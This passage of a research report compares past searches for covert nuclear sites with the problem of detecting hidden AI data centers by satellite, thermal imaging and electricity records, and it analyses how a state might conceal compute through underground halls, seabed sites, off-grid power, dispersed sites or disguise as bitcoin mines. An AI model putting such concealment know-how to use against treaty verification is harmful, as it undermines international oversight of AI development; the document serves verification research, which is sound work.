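The most expensive false alarm concerned tunnels at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. American suspicions began with satellite photographs from 1989 that showed tunneling and pipelines, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. They grew when analysts learned that the military construction unit that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The heaps of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and nearby dams might have supplied cooling water. In October 1998, according to the Federation of American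 Scientists' *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition politician said that the engineers, the wiring and the dam proved that North Korea was building nuclear facilities, and predicted that they would eventually supply eight to ten bombs a year.

North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans see them. It dropped the demand after months of talks. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States offered a project to help grow potatoes and kept sending food aid, which Washington insisted was strictly humanitarian. After the visit, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food through the World Food Program and other organizations. NTI estimated that the food was worth about $300 million.

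Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed every underground area, crossing the complex several times by routes they chose themselves. According to the State Department's report, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The experts judged the space unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team found no changes a year later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

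The visits showed what was in the tunnels but not what North Korea had meant to put there. A State Department spokesman said it was too early in construction to expect relevant equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The experts also thought the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant if it were substantially changed. Ten years later, American officials wanted to avoid the same problem at Fordow.

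Kumchang-ri also weakens Michael Hayden's claim that the cooling pipes would soon have revealed Al Kibar. Analysts studying the Korean tunnels had evidence of pipes, dams and a construction unit that had done nuclear work before, but this evidence still misled them.

The false alarm at Hasakah, in northeastern Syria, began with Khan's contact with a Syrian official. IAEA investigators had letters between the two, and the official had proposed scientific cooperation in 1998, the Associated Press (2011) reported. A Kuwaiti newspaper had claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear site in the city. In satellite images, investigators found a complex almost identical to the enrichment plant Khan had designed for Libya, including the covered parking, according to The Independent. Syria reportedly did not answer requests to visit.

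The story was discredited within days, without an inspection. A reader of the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out that the site was supposed to be a textile plant that had once used East German spinning machines, so someone in Germany should remember it. A German journalist followed up and found Jürgen Grobe, its former chief engineer. Grobe said the plant was finished in 1981, before Khan is thought to have entered the black market, as the Associated Press reported in *Engineer*. The blog also published an analysis of satellite images.

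If Grobe's date is right, Syria could not have built the complex from Khan's plans. The date does not rule out later nuclear use, but apart from the layout there was never much reason to suspect it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011) noted that the IAEA had named other suspect Syrian sites in its reports but never Hasakah. A Syrian official had also said in 2007 that the country turned down an offer from Khan. The alarm seems to have done little harm beyond taking up some investigators' time and producing some embarrassing headlines.

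In 2010 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had announced Natanz, said that Iran had another underground enrichment plant near Qazvin. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim. The group gave the same kind of detail as in 2002. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian uranium enrichment site revealed* lists four entrances, a 200-meter tunnel and three large halls meant for centrifuges, in a defense ministry project that was 85 percent complete and had cost $100 million. The group showed satellite photographs and said it had sources inside the regime.

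Photographs of tunnel entrances support the claim that Iran was digging, but not the claim about centrifuges. One of the group's arguments was also odd. Alireza Jafarzadeh, by then its former spokesman, said that a mountain 80 meters high was needed to block detection of radioactive emissions, although an enrichment plant gives off very little radiation that anyone could detect from a distance. The American government and the IAEA declined to comment. No public evidence has since shown that the tunnels held centrifuges, so the claim may have mainly damaged the group's own credibility.

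The suspicion about Qusayr, in western Syria near the Lebanese border, has not been resolved. In January 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* cited intelligence officials who said that Syria was building an underground nuclear facility there, possibly a reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security published its findings on the claim in March 2018. Satellite images showed five plain buildings and a guard shack. They also suggested that Syria had dug out a lot of limestone and tried to hide it, according to Gross, in *As Israel fetes 2007 strike on Syria nuclear reactor*. A drilling rig in a 2012 image may have been meant to reach groundwater, which could cool a reactor without visible cooling equipment.

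All of this would fit a missile store or a chemical weapons site at least as well. According to Ynet's *Institute*, the Institute said that commercial images could not confirm the story and that an underground reactor would be a huge engineering challenge. It asked for an IAEA inspection but thought this might have to wait until the civil war ended. In the same report it warned that tons of uranium fuel from the Al Kibar project were probably still missing. Inspectors found such fuel in 2026, but nobody has publicly connected it with Qusayr.

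### What the larger studies count

Studies of multiple cases seem at first to contradict one another. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, compares American intelligence estimates with the later historical record for 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated programs more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because of its government's policies at the time. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery later put the number of overestimates at nine of the 16.

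Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, came to a much more favorable conclusion after using archives and declassified files to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In *Good Authority*, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental Europeans' estimates were wrong half the time. Underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct, and most of the errors came early in the period.

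The researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount give one verdict per country and include only countries that tried to build a bomb. A study that scores individual estimates can credit an agency each time it correctly reports that a country is making no progress. Timing is harder to predict. In their introduction to a journal issue that grew out of a 2010 conference, Bowen and colleagues say that the United States was wrong more often than right about when a country might develop a nuclear capability.

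Researchers can also misjudge what happened. In 2010 Montgomery thought the 2002 American warnings about North Korean centrifuges were dubious and cited them as an example of policy distorting intelligence. A few months later, North Korea showed Hecker the centrifuge hall. The program existed, though the warnings may still have exaggerated how far it had progressed.

More fundamentally, these studies assess judgments about whole countries. An agency can correctly judge that North Korea is working on enrichment without knowing where, so a 90 percent score for estimates does not mean that searchers find 90 percent of hidden plants.

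The closest thing to a list of plants is the dataset in *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015). Fuhrmann and Tkach started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and searched public sources for every enrichment and reprocessing plant on which construction began between 1939 and 2012. They required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and 21 of those countries had built at least one plant in secret. A later version of the dataset, *nl_1.2_df*, contains 253 plants. For each plant, it records when construction and operation began and whether the plant was covert at first, but not when or how anyone discovered it. The dataset therefore shows that building in secret is common, but not how long the plants stayed secret.

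Baker comes closest to asking how often inspection systems miss violations. The review, which relies mainly on IAEA and NTI reports, covers three kinds of agreements: those that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. For each kind, Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system in wide use, though weaker earlier systems did fail.

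The strongest system for finding hidden plants combines the IAEA's ordinary safeguards with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Baker calls it nearly untested, because there is no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret enrichment plant, reactor or similar facility while under it. Its main success was detecting smaller undeclared activities in Iran, where inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three suspected sites. Other governments supplied at least some of the locations. With so few trials, a perfect record is weak evidence that the system works, since one that misses half of all secret plants still has an even chance of catching the first.

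The most recent of these works, by Allison and Herzog, models a race between technologies for hiding nuclear work and technologies for detecting it, rather than counting cases. The model subtracts a detection score, which starts at 50, from a concealment score, which starts at 20, so detection begins with a lead of 30. They chose these numbers to represent what they see as the consensus among experts, and they say the model is not meant to predict anything. The model is less useful here than their observation that detection has tended to improve in jumps after an embarrassing failure, as it did after Iraq.

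### The sites in no dataset

These studies all have the same gap, because nobody can record a site that nobody has found. If researchers know of 15 secret plants, they can't tell from that list whether searchers found three-quarters of 20 plants or a quarter of 60. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that some plants may still be secret, and their two-source rule also leaves out any plant that only one intelligence service knows about.

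Baker gives two reasons to think few whole weapons programs remain hidden. First, states want bombs partly for deterrence and prestige, and a secret bomb provides little of either. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new governments tend to reveal what their predecessors did, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, South Africa and Yugoslavia. These arguments are much weaker for individual plants. North Korea, for example, announced its bombs without saying where it had first enriched uranium.

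The best evidence of what searchers miss comes from cases where secrets came out some other way: in Iraq after its defeat, in North Korea when it invited Hecker, in Iran when Israel seized its archive, and in Syria after Assad fell. Each time, outsiders learned of something important that inspectors or public analysts had missed, and sometimes intelligence agencies had too. Four cases are too few to estimate how often searchers miss things, and states that lose wars or attract spies may not be typical. Still, these cases make it hard to believe that searchers find nearly everything.

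The record of false alarms is also incomplete, because the public hears about a mistaken suspicion only if someone leaks it, publishes it or has to negotiate a visit to the site. Fordow was one of several suspected sites in 2006, and the agencies have not said what became of the others. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of suspicions turn out to be right.

### What each kind of evidence can do

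Satellite images were better at showing where sites were than what they were for. Even in the false alarms, the images mostly showed real things. North Korea had dug tunnels at Kumchang-ri, and the complex at Hasakah did resemble Khan's design. Analysts were wrong about the purpose of these sites, and they also failed to recognize what the hall at Yongbyon was for. Images came closest to identifying a site on their own at Natanz, where the pit was still open, but even there the analysts had other information.

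Purchases can show that a country wants a technology, but they seldom show where the country will put it. In Iraq, purchases drew attention to centrifuges and away from calutrons. Good Authority reports that intelligence services judged programs that relied heavily on imports less accurately than others. This surprised Bollfrass, because foreign supply chains should be easier to watch.

People with inside access supplied the most decisive evidence at Al Kibar and reportedly at Fordow, but also some of the weakest claims, including the one about Qazvin. The good reports contained details that others could check against satellite images or, later, the site itself, while nobody could check a claim about centrifuges in a closed tunnel.

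Inspectors can determine what is in a building if someone tells them where to go, the owner lets them in and the equipment has arrived. At Kumchang-ri, the Americans knew where to go, but they had to bargain for months to get in, and they found no equipment.

Combining sources helps most when at least one reveals something that few other kinds of site would have, such as fuel channels in a reactor vessel or mounting pads for 3,000 identical machines. Tunnels, guards, water pipes and an unhelpful government are common to many military sites. Analysts studying Kumchang-ri had several of these common signs, and another would not have told them much.

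## How large a hidden data center would be, and what satellites can see of it

A data center for advanced AI gives off far more heat than Natanz, Al Kibar or Fordow would have. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the owner has to remove it from the building for as long as they run. Most of the equipment for this stands outdoors, as does much of the equipment that supplies the electricity. Satellites can therefore photograph more at a large data center than at Fordow, where the main visible features were tunnel entrances and heaps of rock.

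### The heat of 100,000 chips

Researchers who write about hidden data centers often use 100,000 H100 chips as their example. The chips alone draw about 70 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the rest of the servers and the network switches push the total toward 150 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000. A figure between the two, 130 MW, works out to 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 25 MW reactor at Al Kibar would have given off as much heat as about 19,000 chips.

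Centrifuges use very little power by comparison. Modern commercial enrichment plants need roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the unit of separation work. If each of the 3,000 machines planned for Fordow did 5 SWU a year, the most that the Institute for Science and International Security assumed for Natanz, together they would use 750,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 86 kilowatts. Iran's early centrifuges were probably much less efficient, but even if they needed ten times as much power, they would draw less than 1 MW, about as much as 660 H100s.

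The chips in a hidden data center would not need an especially large building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s would fit in about 2,000 square meters. At that density, 100,000 would fit in 20,000 square meters, which is less than either of the underground halls at Natanz. A state that could dig those halls could also dig one for the chips, but it would have more trouble supplying them with 130 MW of electricity and getting rid of the heat.

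Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing capacity now needs less power. Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The table uses late 2026 estimates for the largest known sites from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. IT power is what the computers and their network draw, excluding cooling.

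| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 127 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 81 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 83 MW |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 119 MW |
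| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | Google | 395 MW | 904,000 | 44 MW |

The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Al Kibar's 25 MW would correspond to about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, and about 57,000 at the efficiency projected for Omaha. These efficiencies are averages for whole sites, some of which still use older chips, so a site with only the newest chips would get more computing power from each megawatt. Cooling and other overheads add about 30 percent to the power across the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers.

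A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would thus be less than a tenth the size of the largest known data centers, and later sites could do the same computing with less power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued for five years, the power needed would fall from 130 MW to 30 MW. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate for the chips themselves, a factor of 1.6 a year, which would reduce the power to 12 MW. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of about three each year.

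But a state that wanted to keep up with the leading companies would need a larger site each year, because those companies are adding computing power faster than their chips are becoming more energy-efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading machine would need 9 GW by June 2030. The amount of heat a hidden project has to conceal therefore depends heavily on whether it aims to match the best current models or only to reproduce what others could do a few years earlier.

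### What appears during construction

The Al Kibar reactor never ran, so there was no heat to detect. The evidence came from the pipes and pump house that Syria had to build to cool it. A data center's cooling equipment can also reveal it before its chips are running.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what each part of a large data center looks like from above and the usual order of construction. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls. They then install cooling equipment and substations, shortly before the owner tests the site and starts it up.

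| Feature | What an analyst can see | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | A very large building with a flat, often pale roof | Early; the bare foundations may show where the rows of computers will go |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | After the roof and walls |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans, distinct only in very sharp images | After the roof and walls |
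| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and steel frames; in China and the Gulf, often a plain building | After the roof and walls |
| Transmission lines | Towers and cables leading to the substation | Before the site can draw power from the grid |
| Gas turbines | Large units in neat rows with round exhaust stacks | Before the site needs their power, sometimes ahead of the full grid connection |

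For about the first year, then, an analyst may see only a large building going up. The most informative features appear late, as the pump house did at Al Kibar. The foundations are an exception, but like the open pit at Natanz, they can be seen only if a satellite passes over before the roof goes on.

Data centers go up quickly, so a late signal leaves little time. The Federation puts the usual time from concept to start-up at 18 to 30 months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around two years for Stargate Abilene, with a few thousand construction workers. The United States took one to two years to discover Natanz, and Israel took more than five years to identify Al Kibar.

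The Federation's study tests satellite images on two sites. One is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows only construction yards and storage units, with nothing to suggest a data center. The builder, Khazna, announced on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

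The other site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. The analyst saw a second substation of about the same size and inferred that it would supply a similar amount, which agreed with the utility's announcement. Photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines on the site in the spring of 2025, although xAI had permits for only 15. xAI removed some after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

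Both sites were already public, so the study shows that satellite images can check an owner's claims, not that they can find a site the owner hasn't disclosed. The Federation itself thinks ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because recent high-resolution images are expensive and the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, however, argues that large data centers are hard to hide because of their massive chillers. Chillers do make a site easier to recognize, but someone still has to look in the right place.

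### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns where to look mainly from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and found a large patch of cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. The Institute for Science and International Security had found Al Kibar in much the same way, starting with a region in the news and an idea of what the building should look like.

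The analysts then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Any one of these might belong to a factory, but together they usually indicate a data center.

The next step is to estimate cooling capacity in megawatts from the cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI has a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which gave a capacity of 210.5 MW based on the number and size of the fans. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

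Cooling has to remove heat from power supplies and lights as well as computers, so the analysts divide its capacity by an overhead factor:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

To get the peak power of the whole facility, they multiply the IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others. To estimate the number of chips, they work out which model the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

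Permits and company documents can be used to check estimates of a data center's power. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and their power. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but at the largest sites they increasingly buy fewer. Some companies publish a site's power or number of chips. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

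Epoch AI's cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the owner runs it. In practice, its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of figures from other sources. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same figures, so it may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

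In the largest published mistake, the analysts took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and the model gave 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller one. Amazon's standard data centers pose a different difficulty because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

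On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States and has not tried to find everything, so the estimate does not mean that satellites miss half of all data centers. Still, more than half of the world's capacity may be missing from the best public database, although most owners of the missing capacity have no particular reason to hide it.

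A secret site would be harder to measure than the ones in the database. It would have no public permits or company reports, and analysts might not know who owned it, so they could not easily guess which chips were inside. A site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 77,000 H100s. With the same power, it would have 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency and about 229,000 at the efficiency projected for Omaha. Images can therefore give a fair idea of a hidden site's power but only a rough idea of its computing capacity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number or type of chips.

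### What thermal images have shown

It is also hard to tell from ordinary images whether a finished data center is running. Thermal satellites, which record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, can help. The British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with pixels 3.5 meters across, of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu says the image shows which parts of the site were active and which dormant.

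SatVu's image is good evidence that a satellite can see the heat of a large computing site, but weaker evidence that anyone can measure the site's workload from that heat. SatVu sells such images, and its release did not include power records from the mine to compare with the image. The image would also look much the same if the machines were training an AI model.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. This is plausible because the cooling system has to start when the chips do. Clouds block infrared light, however, although SatVu describes its monitoring as working regardless of weather. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that the company's second satellite, HotSat-2, was launched on March 30, 2026, and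 had begun commercial operations by late June.

Each of SatVu's thermal images covers 16 square kilometers, so searching all of Iran once would take about 100,000 of them. Older thermal satellites cover more ground but show less detail. A thermal pixel from Landsat 8 is 100 meters on a side, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of it. Thermal cameras are more useful for checking a site already picked out. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras for this, but a state hiding a data center can keep drones out of its airspace.

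### Where the 10 MW threshold comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below that. That threshold would be very useful to treaty drafters because it suggests how small a site inspectors could hope to find. The claim rests on a single 2025 data center classifier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer.

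According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample. It missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the method's true limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that the classifier always misses small sites.

The test also differed from a real search because it used known data centers whose owners had not disguised them. The success rate measures only how many of the real data centers the program recognized, not how many factories and warehouses it would wrongly flag, and there could be many of those across a whole country.

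Koopmanschap and Barten give an engineering argument for the threshold. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

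The argument works well for an owner who builds as cheaply as possible. Someone hiding a data center could put the same chips in a building ten times as large, a size at which cooling towers would be common. They could also avoid towers by using air-cooled chillers, which work even at large sites such as Stargate Abilene. A 10 MW site would need only about ten chillers of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

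They acknowledge that the threshold rests on one analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. They also conclude that nobody can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it. Others who work with satellite images are more cautious even about undisguised sites. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that it can miss sites below 100 MW. So 10 MW is better understood as the size at which a program could recognize an undisguised data center in an image of the right place.

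Even if the threshold were exact, a data center could fit more computing power under it each year as efficiency improves. Ten megawatts runs about 7,700 H100s, but at the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, it would run the equivalent of about 23,000.

### Underground, off the grid, or in many places

Putting the chips inside a mountain would hide the building, but the heat would still have to come out. Even Fordow, whose centrifuges needed less than 1 MW, had water chillers in a building outside. A hall with 100,000 H100s would need well over a hundred times as much cooling.

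The owner could copy Syria and send the heat into a river or the sea through buried pipes. A 130 MW data center would need about three cubic meters of water a second, five times as much as Al Kibar, if it warmed the water by 10 degrees Celsius. Satellites might be able to see the warm water. Teague and colleagues mention that satellites tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 kilometers. But that plant was far larger and released its water at the surface.

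Teague and colleagues calculated how much a 150 to 200 MW data center on the seabed would warm the water's surface if it released its heat at a depth of about 35 meters. In a current faster than 0.17 meters a second, which is slow for coastal water, the surface would warm by less than its normal variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. In a lake or sheltered inlet, it could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which a satellite might detect. The same reasoning suggests that an underground data center near the coast could hide much of its heat by releasing it deep in moving water. Laying the pipes would still be visible, as it was at Al Kibar.

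The seabed is a less attractive hiding place, mainly because the hardware used for large training runs needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. Building the site would also be conspicuous. The owner would need 75 to 100 steel capsules and a heavy power cable that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building a much easier way to cheat.

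A data center with its own power plant needs no transmission line, and its demand will not show up in the grid operator's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, which each produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state with similar technology might power a covert site with such reactors. The site would then release more heat than if it drew power from the grid. A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity would produce about 390 MW of heat to run a 130 MW data center, and all of that heat would end up in the surroundings. Gas turbines also waste much of their fuel's energy as heat, and they need a pipeline or many fuel deliveries.

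Splitting the project across many sites would do more to hide it from satellites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each, which would train one model together over long-distance connections. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the 10 MW threshold. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, each would draw little more than 4 MW. They suppose that this might cost 30 percent more than a single site, which a government could easily afford. It also depends on further progress in training across distant sites, which they expect but regard as uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists decentralized training as a challenge in finding hidden data centers, and recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

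Twenty sites also give searchers twenty chances to find one. If each site had a 5 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, searchers would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would probably also make the others easier to find. A government would save time and money by building all of them to one design, but an analyst who found one would then know what the other nineteen looked like. Epoch AI's analysts recognized Amazon's buildings in Mississippi this way.

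## Why an undeclared AI data center is hard to tell from an ordinary one

An analyst may be fairly sure that a large building with cooling towers and a substation is a data center, but it may well be an ordinary commercial one. At Al Kibar, by contrast, CIA analysts could rule out the innocent explanations one at a time, because none of them fitted the building. A secret AI project could also rent half the halls at a commercial site whose other customers are banks and video services. The building, owner and power contract would then be genuine, and only the tenant or the work running on the chips would be hidden.

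The landlord may not know much either. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies leasing data center space to many customers often have limited information on how much power each server uses. The largest cloud companies know more, but they treat the figures as business secrets. Epoch AI sometimes cannot establish who uses a site even after a thorough analysis, because AI companies' rental deals are often confidential. Secrecy about a site's users is normal in this industry, though it would have been suspicious at a nuclear plant.

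The building could also pass for another kind of facility. A bitcoin mine is probably the best cover, since it too has rows of hot machines, heavy cooling and a substation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW and as much as 500 MW at a single site. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses also draw a lot of power around the clock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state might put its data center inside a power station, where large electrical equipment and waste heat are expected.

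### Fifty false alarms for one hidden project

Imagine 1,000 large sites, one of which houses a hidden AI project. Analysts have a test that flags 95 percent of hidden projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary sites. That sounds like a good test. But 5 percent of 999 ordinary sites is about 50 false alarms, so the chance that any given flagged site is the right one is only about 2 percent. (The error rates are made up for the example. Nobody has published real ones for disguised data centers.)

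A thousand sites is a realistic number. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount because they lacked data on many corporate and Chinese sites. With 335 sites, the test would give about 17 false alarms, and a flagged site would have a 5 percent chance of being the right one. With 1,325 sites, there would be about 66 false alarms, and the chance would fall to 1.4 percent. The number of sites is probably higher now, because the estimate predates most of the AI building boom.

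Smaller data centers are much more common. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and the same test would produce 500 to 1,500 false alarms among them. A state that splits its project among many small sites can therefore hide them among a larger number of ordinary data centers.

If a second kind of evidence is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it will clear all but two or three of the 50 innocent sites.

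| Independent tests that must all flag the site | Ordinary sites still flagged | Chance that the hidden project is still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 86% | 87% |

Each added test also slightly raises the chance of missing the hidden project. Adding a test is usually still worthwhile, but that depends on the tests failing for different reasons. If they fail for similar reasons, the second test might wrongly flag half of the innocent sites that the first one did. That would leave 25 innocent sites, and the chance that a flagged site is the hidden project would rise only from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent.

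Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, which they regard as independent evidence. The combination does make a hidden site harder to miss, since a building that looks like a warehouse may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But it helps less with ruling out false alarms, because the two sources are closely related. A bitcoin mine has large coolers because it uses a lot of electricity, so it will resemble an AI data center in both the images and the records.

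Visiting all 50 flagged sites would take more negotiation than any government could manage. The United States needed months of talks to get access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri alone.

### Guards, permits and customers

Guards are weak evidence of a covert site because ordinary data centers also have them, along with fences, cameras and checkpoints, to protect expensive chips and customers' data. An anti-aircraft battery, which first drew the CIA's attention to Fordow, would be more unusual. But since the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers, a government in the Middle East might want to defend a purely commercial site too. A location on a military base would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but armed forces run data centers for many purposes besides training AI models.

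A missing permit is only a slightly better sign of a secret site. Epoch AI finds American permits useful, but notes that local governments differ in what they publish and that rules vary even more between countries. In a country that publishes no permits, the lack of one doesn't distinguish a secret site from any other. A site can also lack a permit without being secret, as xAI's did for its extra gas turbines in Memphis.

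A data center with no visible customers may still be an ordinary one, because a company that builds ahead of demand may not have any yet. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or roughly $3 billion for a 100 MW site. A small company with no known backers would have trouble explaining an investment like that, but a state can supply a plausible owner, and the owner can say that its contracts are confidential.

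### Does the power use match the story?

Analysts can also check whether a site's power use fits the business its owner claims to run there. A furniture warehouse, for example, would not need 100 MW. The check is much less useful when the claimed business also needs a lot of power.

Hourly electricity records add little information. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a large and fairly steady industrial load at hourly resolution, because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months. The load from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, varies with the number and difficulty of their requests. Hourly records might therefore help to distinguish a training site from one that serves users, but a steady load could also come from a smelter or a bitcoin mine.

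A more ambitious idea is to estimate from a data center's electricity use how much computing it did, and compare that with what the owner reported. Wasil and colleagues thought a good energy measurement should give a reasonable estimate of the number of operations, though perhaps only precise enough to expose large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea against an owner who cheats in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), and found that measuring total power use puts only a weak limit on how much computing the owner could hide.

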